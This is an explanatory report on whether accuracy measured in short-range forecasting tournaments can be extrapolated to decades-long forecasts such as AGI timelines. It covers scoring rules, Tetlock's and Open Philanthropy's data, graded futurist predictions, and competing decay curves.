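# Extrapolating short-horizon forecasting skill to decades-long AI forecasts

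## What does it mean for forecasts to get worse with distance?

A judgmental forecast is a probability that a person, rather than a statistical model, assigns to a future event after weighing evidence. Researchers study these forecasts by asking people questions with checkable answers and later comparing their probabilities with what happened. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known, and the forecast horizon is the time between the forecast and that resolution. For example, a forecast made on 1 January about a vote on 1 March has a horizon of two months. Forecasting tournaments have produced millions of forecasts with horizons of weeks or months, but scored forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, usually called "long-range", are rare.

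Many forecasts about artificial intelligence are long-range. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each year. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly an AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of it happening by 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40%.

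Nobody can score that forecast in time for the score to be useful, because although a "yes" could come early, a "no" can't be confirmed until 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the absence of any resolved AGI forecast among the main obstacles to judging AGI forecasters. Long experiments could supply the missing evidence, but each takes at least ten years to produce its first result, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Asking many questions at once is of limited help, because hundreds of ten-year forecasts from the same date would share sources of error, as Dillon (2021) notes in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. A pandemic or an economic slump could make a large share of them wrong at once.

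The evidence comes mainly from shorter horizons, and much of it from two projects by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the Expert Political Judgment project, which ended in 2003, Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Most of the project's forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. A small side exercise looked up to 25 years ahead, and its forecasts could not all be checked until 2022.

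The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran from 2011 to 2015. It was one of five university groups that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded to compete at forecasting world events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project recruited volunteers, won every year, and put the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams. A typical question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Questions typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and Muehlhauser says most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. IARPA (2017) later released the data publicly.

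### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A forecast that gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within twenty years will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the AI arrives by then, so even after twenty years nobody could learn anything about the forecaster's judgment from the score. A full timeline gives a probability for every year, which provides more numbers to score, but all the scores depend on when a single event happens.

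Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 40 of them, the forecaster is overconfident about rain. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so we can't judge anyone's calibration from a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI.

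Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly picked event that did not. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* uses the same measure for medical tests. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If a forecaster gave 80% and 40% to two events that happened, and 60% and 10% to two that did not, there are four ways to pair an event that happened with one that did not. The forecaster ranked every pair correctly except 40% and 60%, so the AUC is 0.75.

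Writing for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser described the AUC as roughly how often forecasters were on "the right side of maybe", meaning that they gave more than 50% to the answer that turned out to be correct. This description is loose. A forecaster who gives 20% to every event that happens and 10% to every event that doesn't has a perfect AUC of 1, but is on the wrong side of maybe for every event that happens.

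These numbers mean little without a comparison. The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. If 3 of 60 comparable governments fall in a typical year, the base rate is 5% a year. A baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat, such as "nothing changes", which would be right about 57 of those 60 governments. Skill is accuracy relative to a stated baseline. A Brier score of 0.15 is 40% better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but three times as bad as the roughly 0.05 they would get by giving every government a 5% chance of falling. A forecaster can get a good raw score without knowing anything unusual if the questions are easy, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether world population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years.

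Raw scores can also get worse with the horizon while the forecaster's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over one year, the forecaster says 1% and expects a Brier score of about 0.01. Over 25 years, the chance that the event happens at least once is about 22%, and the expected score is about 0.17. The raw score is about seventeen times worse, but skill relative to the base rate is zero at both horizons. A decay curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the horizon grows, therefore needs a baseline recomputed at each horizon.

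Forecasts can appear to get better with distance, depending on which questions are compared. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav distinguishes between following the same question to see whether forecasts improve as its resolution approaches and comparing questions that stay open for years with questions that stay open for days. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, forecasts on the same question improved as resolution approached, but longer-running questions drew slightly more accurate forecasts than shorter ones. People may ask easier questions about the far future, so this result doesn't show that the far future is easier to predict.

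### Three meanings of "no better than chance"

People often claim that the accuracy of long-range forecasts falls to chance. This can mean at least three things, and the claim can be true of a set of forecasts in one sense and false in another.

On one reading, forecasters do no better than someone who always says 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Dillon notes that picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100% would give a worse score, 0.33. The baseline also depends on the number of possible answers. Some questions in Tetlock's early work had three, so Muehlhauser's "dart-throwing chimp", which chooses at random, would be right a third of the time rather than half.

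Another way to read the scores is to compare the forecasters with someone who knows only the base rate. In one large part of Dillon's data, 41% of questions resolved "yes", and saying 41% every time would have scored 0.242, close to the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The two benchmarks differ much more for rare events. If 5% of the events happen, the base-rate forecaster scores about 0.05, so a score of 0.10 is much better than always saying 50% but twice as bad as using the base rate.

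The remaining reading is about discrimination: the forecasters cannot tell the events that will happen from those that won't, and their AUC is 0.5.

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) contains all three. The researchers asked lead investigators for the probability that their own trial would get a statistically significant result on its main outcome, recruit its planned number of patients, and finish on time. They then compared the answers with what happened in 104, 281 and 536 trials respectively.

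| What investigators forecast | Their Brier score | Always saying 50% | Saying the base rate | Their AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant main result | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators' forecasts of the main result were no better than a coin flip by the Brier score but clearly better than chance by the AUC. They had some idea which trials would succeed, but poor calibration cancelled the benefit in the Brier score. Their forecasts of whether trials would finish on time failed by every standard. They gave an average probability of 72%, but only 13% of the trials finished on time, and the AUC was too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing.

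Confusion between these standards has also affected the reputation of *Expert Political Judgment*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on several kinds of question, but that the project never showed they were no better than dart-throwing chimps. They complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

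A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between events that happen and events that don't. Foster and Hart (2022) give an example in *Calibeating* in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, the second because it rains on exactly half of the days. But the second forecaster doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, and so has an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, compared with a Brier score of 0 for the first.

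The fault can also run the other way. Someone who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one sorts the days perfectly and is badly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.0625. Foster and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. In symbols,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement}.$$

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Refinement is how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, and lower is better. The 75/25 forecaster's score is all calibration error, which relabelling the forecasts would remove. The 50% forecaster's score is all refinement, which relabelling can't reduce because the forecaster lacks knowledge about the weather. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise warns that forecasters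 who always state the base rate count as calibrated, though sharper forecasts would be more useful for making decisions.

As the horizon lengthens, forecasters can lose the ability to tell which events will happen but stay calibrated, or they can lose that ability and become overconfident too. Suppose that, twenty years ahead, nobody has any information about which of many possible events will happen, and that 20% of them will. A forecaster who recognises this says 20% each time, stays perfectly calibrated, and gets a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who keeps making confident forecasts, with 90% on a random fifth of the events and 10% on the rest, has an expected score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% throughout. Both have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but only the overconfident forecaster would mislead someone who relied on the probabilities.

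It is unclear what baseline a cautious forecaster should fall back on for AGI. There are no past cases of AGI being developed from which to calculate a base rate, so any baseline has to come from a looser comparison, such as with other technologies that people hoped for.

### Extending a curve and trusting a person

People who use short-range evidence to judge a long-range forecast may be making either of two inferences. The two inferences need different evidence, and one can be sound when the other isn't.

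One way to estimate a group's accuracy at an untested horizon is to extend the curve of its accuracy at several shorter horizons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's AUC is 0.90 at three months and 0.80 at twelve. If the AUC falls by the same amount every month, it reaches 0.5 a little after three years. If it falls by the same amount every time the horizon quadruples, it is still 0.60 at sixteen years. Both projections fit the two points exactly. Muehlhauser made a cautious projection of this kind from the Good Judgment Project's accuracy curve, which covers only about the last year before questions closed.

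The other inference is that people who forecast better than others at short range deserve more trust at long range. There is good evidence that some people do forecast better at short range. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and found that individual differences in skill were fairly stable over time. Dillon thinks some reliance on short-range records is probably unavoidable, since hardly anyone lives long enough to build a record of independent long-range forecasts.

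A group could stay fairly accurate at twenty years because it forecasts things that change slowly, such as national borders. Its best short-range forecasters might still have no edge over the rest at that distance, if their edge came from following the news closely and revising quickly. If instead discrimination falls to zero for everyone, so that no one can tell which events will happen and which won't, a forecaster who falls back on the base rate will still outscore one who doesn't, and that habit might well show up in a short-range record.

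For AI, forecasting skill also has to transfer from one kind of question to another. Sarma and colleagues contrast asking whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by 2025 with asking when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. A person may be well calibrated on the first kind of question, which has a fixed date and a published score, but poorly calibrated on the second, which has a longer horizon and where people disagree about what would count as a "yes".

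## Is there a scored record of forecasts ten or more years ahead?

Some long-range forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened, such as those published in the 1960s about the year 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when choosing what to fund. Luke Muehlhauser tried to make this comparison for the organization and reported in 2019 that he had learned little.

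### Muehlhauser's search

Muehlhauser points out that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with believers citing old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing failures. He looked instead for studies in which researchers checked every forecast in a large collection of long-range forecasts. He wanted collections that covered a range of subjects, so he set aside studies of a few economic or environmental indicators and of quantities with long statistical records.

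He found only a few, including a 2002 paper by Richard Albright on a famous book of predictions, a 2013 study of technology forecasts by Fye and colleagues, and a 2018 study of forecasts about military technology by Kott and Perconti. He thought they all shared many weaknesses, such as vague forecasts and no usable baseline.

Muehlhauser also collected old forecasting exercises that he might score himself, but soon decided that scoring them would take more effort than the results were worth. Instead he commissioned a follow-up from the team behind the 2013 study, whose methods were unusually transparent. The new study, Mullins (2018), was designed to cover only long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the plan in advance and aimed for at least 400 forecasts whose outcomes could be checked.

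Muehlhauser chose the source documents after a quick skim. He required authors who were trying to say which developments were more likely, rather than just sketching possible futures, and who expected the future to differ from the present. He also preferred documents from between about 1965 and 2007 whose authors had worked hard, knew the task was difficult, and wrote for demanding readers such as government agencies. The sample leaned towards careful work, so even a clear result might not have applied to ordinary long-range forecasts.

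The result was unclear, largely because Mullins scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas the deep-space communication stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. In 1978, someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

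The same rule helped other forecasters. One had written that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That forecast doesn't say when anything will first happen, yet many forecasts of this type received a timing error of zero. The study also compared the forecasters' success rate with random guessing, but calculated the rate for guesses as if every forecast were about timing. Muehlhauser found neither this comparison nor the one in the 2013 study convincing. He advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results, though he thought other researchers might usefully rescore the forecasts by a different method.

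### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser listed seven reasons why he had learned so little. The most basic is that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored, because we know the actual level was about 370. But in 1964 another forecaster wrote that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess.

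When a question is vague, forecasters can name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict. The forecasting website Metaculus did this with a question about whether two groups of inventors would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle the question, and three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. This approach takes a lot of effort, and forecasters end up partly predicting the judges' psychology. Over several decades, the judges may also die or lose interest.

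Some precise forecasts are hard to check because nobody kept the right records. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but the sources differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. A government agency may no longer publish the same statistic thirty years after a forecast is made.

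Forecasters also usually didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities. Muehlhauser cites an example from *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. In 1961 US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. Some researchers have proposed ways to infer a probability from a forecaster's wording, but Muehlhauser wanted to see much more testing before relying on them.

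Most studies also have no baseline, so a reader cannot tell how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser suggests using either a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight-line continuation of the previous trend. For example, the carbon dioxide concentration was about 327 parts per million in 1972, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 43. Continuing the trend of the 1960s would have given roughly 352 and missed by about 18. The actual forecast did better than both, missing by 10. Hardly any old forecasts allow this comparison, because most concern inventions or events for which there was no trend to continue.

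Forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked the forecasts. Few studies had people compete on the same questions, and some studies that planned to check their forecasts lacked a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. A count of correct forecasts, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely does just as well by claiming to be certain.

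Even when one group of forecasters clearly does better than another, the reason is often unclear. If forecasters who used a formal method beat those who relied on intuition, the method might be the reason, but they might also have been better informed or have chosen easier questions. Randomly assigning people to methods would separate these explanations, but few studies did so.

Muehlhauser's last obstacle is relevance. Tetlock's projects avoid most of the other problems, but few of their results at the time concerned horizons of ten years or more, and the main set of 25-year results came out only in 2023. Their questions also differed from Open Philanthropy's. Tetlock asked experts which party would hold a majority two elections later, which is very hard to predict in an established democracy. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants depended on a steady trend continuing, which may be easier to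 forecast. But its staff wrote their questions quickly and seldom had a base rate to start from, so it is hard to say whether Open Philanthropy should have expected to do better or worse than Tetlock's experts.

These obstacles limit what anyone can learn from old forecasts, but they are not evidence that the forecasters were bad. If a study's results cannot be used to distinguish good long-range forecasters from poor ones, a reader should remain about as uncertain as before.

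### What a hit rate leaves out

Albright's paper shows the problem well because its design was simple and its result is easy to quote. It concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who became a leading figure in the study of the future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that he and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

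To score the list, Albright had eight experts with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5 (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant something that might still happen, and a 5 meant roughly "what were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

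About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges agreed most about clearly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques" for keeping fit.

The 45% figure is little evidence of skill or its absence without the probabilities Kahn and Wiener gave their forecasts. They said in the book that they would probably endorse between 90% and 95% of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser rejected a milder reading, on which they thought that most of the innovations had a good chance but not a 90% chance. His reason was that the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 in favour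 are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more likely than that.

If Kahn and Wiener gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If they had instead given each one a 45% chance, the same list with the same hit rate would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.25.

How much skill the hit rate shows also depends on how surprising the forecasts were. If well-informed people in 1967 would have expected 20 of the 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, the 45 that did arrive would show foresight on Kahn and Wiener's part. If those people would have expected 60, Kahn and Wiener did worse than informed opinion. Nobody polled such people at the time, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

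A single list of likely events also cannot measure discrimination, because it has no unlikely events to compare them with. Kahn and Wiener made such a comparison possible by listing, besides the 100 very likely innovations and the 25 less likely ones, ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. If a larger share of the first list had come true than of the second, and a larger share of the second than of the third, that would be evidence that they could tell likely technologies from unlikely ones, however overconfident they were about each.

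A perfect record can be just as hard to interpret. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. He won, and the United Kingdom left a month later. His record suggests he is good at spotting bad bets, but we can learn little from it about whether he could have forecast large changes.

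Hit rates in other studies vary widely. In a 1976 study, George Wise found that fewer than half of American predictions about technology made between 1890 and 1940 had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own fields than other people, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Two other papers from Muehlhauser's list reported overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. The forecasters in the first paper may have been better, had easier questions, or had more generous judges.

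### Is the futurists' record "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was more positive. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and critics had replied that past attempts to foresee the distant future had gone badly. He answered them in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for which he had asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their forecasts.

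Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff and contractors picked out predictions with some bearing on technology. They graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. He left the ambiguous cases out of his percentages, and the last column below shows the effect of counting them as wrong.

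| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov did best on predictions about what technology would be able to do, with 11 right and 4 wrong. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact each other from anywhere, but also expected huge fusion-powered factories to extract metals from the sea. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was "really bad". Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the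 common cold and in another that it would be conquered, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's predictions looked impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. He thought the three together did about as well as you would expect of thoughtful people making a casual attempt. He acknowledged that he had no numerical benchmark and relied on his own judgment of how hard the predictions were.

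Arb tried to deal with this by rating how difficult the predictions were. Predictions rated difficult should come true less often than the rest, but only Heinlein's fit that pattern, with one right out of 17. Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right and 45% of the rest, while Asimov got 48% and 42%. These differences may be due to chance, since only 24 of Clarke's predictions and 21 of Asimov's were rated difficult. It may also be hard for people who know what happened to judge how surprising a prediction was sixty years ago.

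A blogger who scored a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found much lower accuracy. Many of the predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Among the futurists with enough usable predictions, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Part of the difference comes from which forecasters the graders chose. Kurzweil expected very rapid progress in almost every field, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were, in Karnofsky's words, about progress not being "too exciting". The graders also used different rules. The blogger counted near misses as wrong and did not score statements that something "may well" happen, since nothing could prove them false. Arb marked at least one such statement by Asimov as right. It also gave Asimov credit for predicting that the effects of pollution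 would become more apparent. The blogger would have given no credit for predicting that an existing trend would continue.

Kurzweil's grades show how much these choices matter. Volunteers rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Stuart Armstrong, who reported the results in 2020, added up all the ratings. Karnofsky relied on these totals, in which 52% of ratings were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The blogger objected that each volunteer had rated a different selection of predictions, so the totals don't show what share of the predictions came true. Only 3 of the 105 count as true if we average each prediction's ratings and round to the nearest grade, but 14 do if we take each prediction's most common rating. One of those 14 was that cochlear implants, a type of hearing device,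 would be very effective and widely used. Many volunteers rated it false, probably because Kurzweil had not defined either phrase.

Strict grading is better for finding out whether a forecaster made checkable claims that came true. But it can hide useful foresight, because a prediction that comes true a year late gets the same mark as one that never comes true, and that difference would matter a great deal to someone planning for a new technology. Neither approach solves the problem of the missing baseline. The two sets of scores show that futurists' hit rates can vary severalfold depending on which futurist is chosen and who does the grading, so "about half right" is not a reliable estimate of how often long-range predictions come true.

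Karnofsky's case for taking AI forecasts seriously depends only partly on that estimate. He argued that recent AI forecasters had put far more work into the subject than the three novelists, with large surveys of researchers, long reports, calibration training and explicit probabilities. He thought that even if their forecasts were no better than Asimov's, a roughly even chance of being right would justify concern. The blogger replied that explicit probabilities help only if they come from a deep understanding of the subject, and that attaching a number to a guess can make it look more reliable than it is. Arb's data can't settle this disagreement, because the three novelists did not give probabilities.

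Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, and language models may reduce the work needed to score more writers. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, describes a small test for the forecasting organisation Sage, in which a language model extracted and graded predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. It generally graded more harshly than Arb, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the grades closer. Automated grading would allow larger samples, but the writers' predictions would still lack probabilities.

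### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Because the historical record is poor, Muehlhauser proposed that Open Philanthropy keep making numerical forecasts and eventually learn from its own results. Staff who investigate a possible grant can add predictions to their write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. One prediction gave a 20% chance that researchers would test a COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers before July 2022. Another gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. These forecasts avoid some of the worst problems with old ones because the probabilities are explicit and someone plans to check them.

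Prieto (2022) published the first results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of these as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, often because the grant was still active. Staff had left the remaining 115 unassessed, for reasons that included vague wording, the effort of finding out what had happened, and conditions that were never met. So 45% of the predictions that had come due had no usable result, even though the system was designed for scoring and most of the horizons were short.

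The forecasts that have resolved were well calibrated. Events that staff gave a chance of up to 20% happened 17% of the time, and those they gave a 60% to 80% chance happened 67% of the time. The main exception was the eight events they rated above 90% likely, of which only five happened.

Open Phil's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, about 13% better than always saying 50%, roughly the base rate. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022), a set of workshop slides, attributes only 0.004 of the score to calibration error and nearly all the rest to limited ability to tell which events would happen. Muehlhauser suspected that this was because staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. People can learn to be calibrated by recognising the limits of what they know, but they need information about the subject to tell likely events from unlikely ones.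 The slides also report no sign that accuracy was improving over time.

Open Philanthropy's predictions still provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. About half had horizons of two years or less, 13% had horizons of four years or more, and very few looked decades ahead. Open Philanthropy adopted its name only in 2014, so no ten-year forecast made under that name could have reached its end date by March 2022.

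Within this range, longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but Prieto suspected that staff were choosing easier questions when they looked further ahead. The difficulty of some forecasts may also depend more on the number of steps in a project than on the time it takes. If a research team starts a year late, for example, predicting what it will find may be no harder. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, and may have scored them generously. Prieto did the analysis after looking at the data and described its hypotheses as exploratory.

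Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, close to Open Philanthropy's 0.217. But the questions were very different, and the volunteers could revise their forecasts as news came in, while grant staff forecast only once.

Prieto's figures appear to be the latest the organisation has published. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but it still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes, and its grantmakers still make predictions about their grants. GiveWell, a separate grantmaker, has also begun reviewing its forecasts. GiveWell (2024) reported that its researchers and the organisations they work with often underestimated how long things would take, and planned to repeat the review every year.

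## Can an accuracy curve from one-year tournaments be extended to ten years?

Tournaments have produced detailed data on how accuracy changes over the first year, which researchers could try to extend to longer horizons. The best-known curve comes from the Good Judgment Project's fourth-year report to IARPA, *Exploring the Optimal Forecasting Frontier*. The report is unpublished, but Muehlhauser reproduced the curve, with permission, in a footnote to his 2019 study for Open Philanthropy.

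### What the first year looks like

The graph plots AUC against the number of days before a question closed, for both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. It covers yes-or-no questions from the second, third and fourth years of the tournament, but not conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first.

Just before questions closed, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were both almost always right. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters still did much better. Superforecasters were less accurate 125 days before closing than just before it, but about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

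Muehlhauser wrote that we can't know how quickly the superforecasters' accuracy would have declined if the questions had run for much longer, but that an extrapolation is "at least compatible" with "fairly slowly". This is a weak claim, because a year of data is also compatible with a collapse in the third year. In his main text, he wrote that we can learn little from the project about horizons of ten years or more.

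The claim also applies only to superforecasters. The ordinary forecasters' curve had already fallen to about chance after a year, so extending it to ten years would imply that they couldn't distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

Other data support the finding that superforecasters keep an advantage for most of a year. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites Tetlock and Gardner's result that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a seminar, Tetlock reported a wider gap, about 400 days against about 80.

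*Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) found something similar in later data, comparing 219 superforecasters with about 14,000 users of a public forecasting website on the same 108 questions. The public forecasters' average error 30 days before a question resolved was larger than the superforecasters' average error at any point up to 300 days before. The study comes from Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' forecasts. The questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, so many can't have contributed to the averages near 300 days.

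### Three curves through two points

An invented example shows how little a year of data can reveal about the tenth year. Let skill be 2 × AUC − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a group of forecasters has a skill of 0.6 at four months (AUC 0.80) and 0.5 at twelve months (AUC 0.75). At least three simple curves pass through both points.

The first extrapolation is a straight line. Skill fell by 0.1 in eight months, or 0.0125 a month. At that rate, it would lose the remaining 0.5 in another 40 months and reach zero at 52 months, a little over four years.

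The second is an exponential curve, on which skill falls by the same proportion in every period of equal length. Here skill fell by a sixth in eight months, so with $t$ in months,

$$S(t) = 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{(t-12)/8}.$$

Ten years is 108 months after the twelve-month point, or 13.5 periods of eight months. Multiplying 0.5 by 5/6 for each period gives about 0.04.

The third is a power law, on which skill falls by the same proportion every time the horizon grows by the same factor. Going from four months to twelve triples the horizon and costs a sixth of the skill, so every further tripling also costs a sixth:

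$$S(t) = 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{t}{12}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(6/5)}{\ln 3} \approx 0.166.$$

Ten years is ten times as long as twelve months, so the twelve-month skill is multiplied by $10^{-0.166}$, or about 0.68, which gives a skill of 0.34 at ten years. At thirty years the skill is still 0.28.

| Forecast horizon | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
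| 8 months | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 30 years | 0 | less than 0.001 | 0.28 |

If either of the first two curves holds, a ten-year forecast is worthless or nearly so. If the third holds, the forecasters would still rank about two out of three pairs of events correctly at a ten-year horizon, and almost as many at thirty years.

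Collecting more forecasts within the first year would hardly help distinguish the curves. At eight months, they differ by less than 0.02 in skill, or less than 0.01 in AUC. Chance errors are much larger. If a tournament has 100 questions and 30 of the events happen, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error (typical chance error) of about 0.05.

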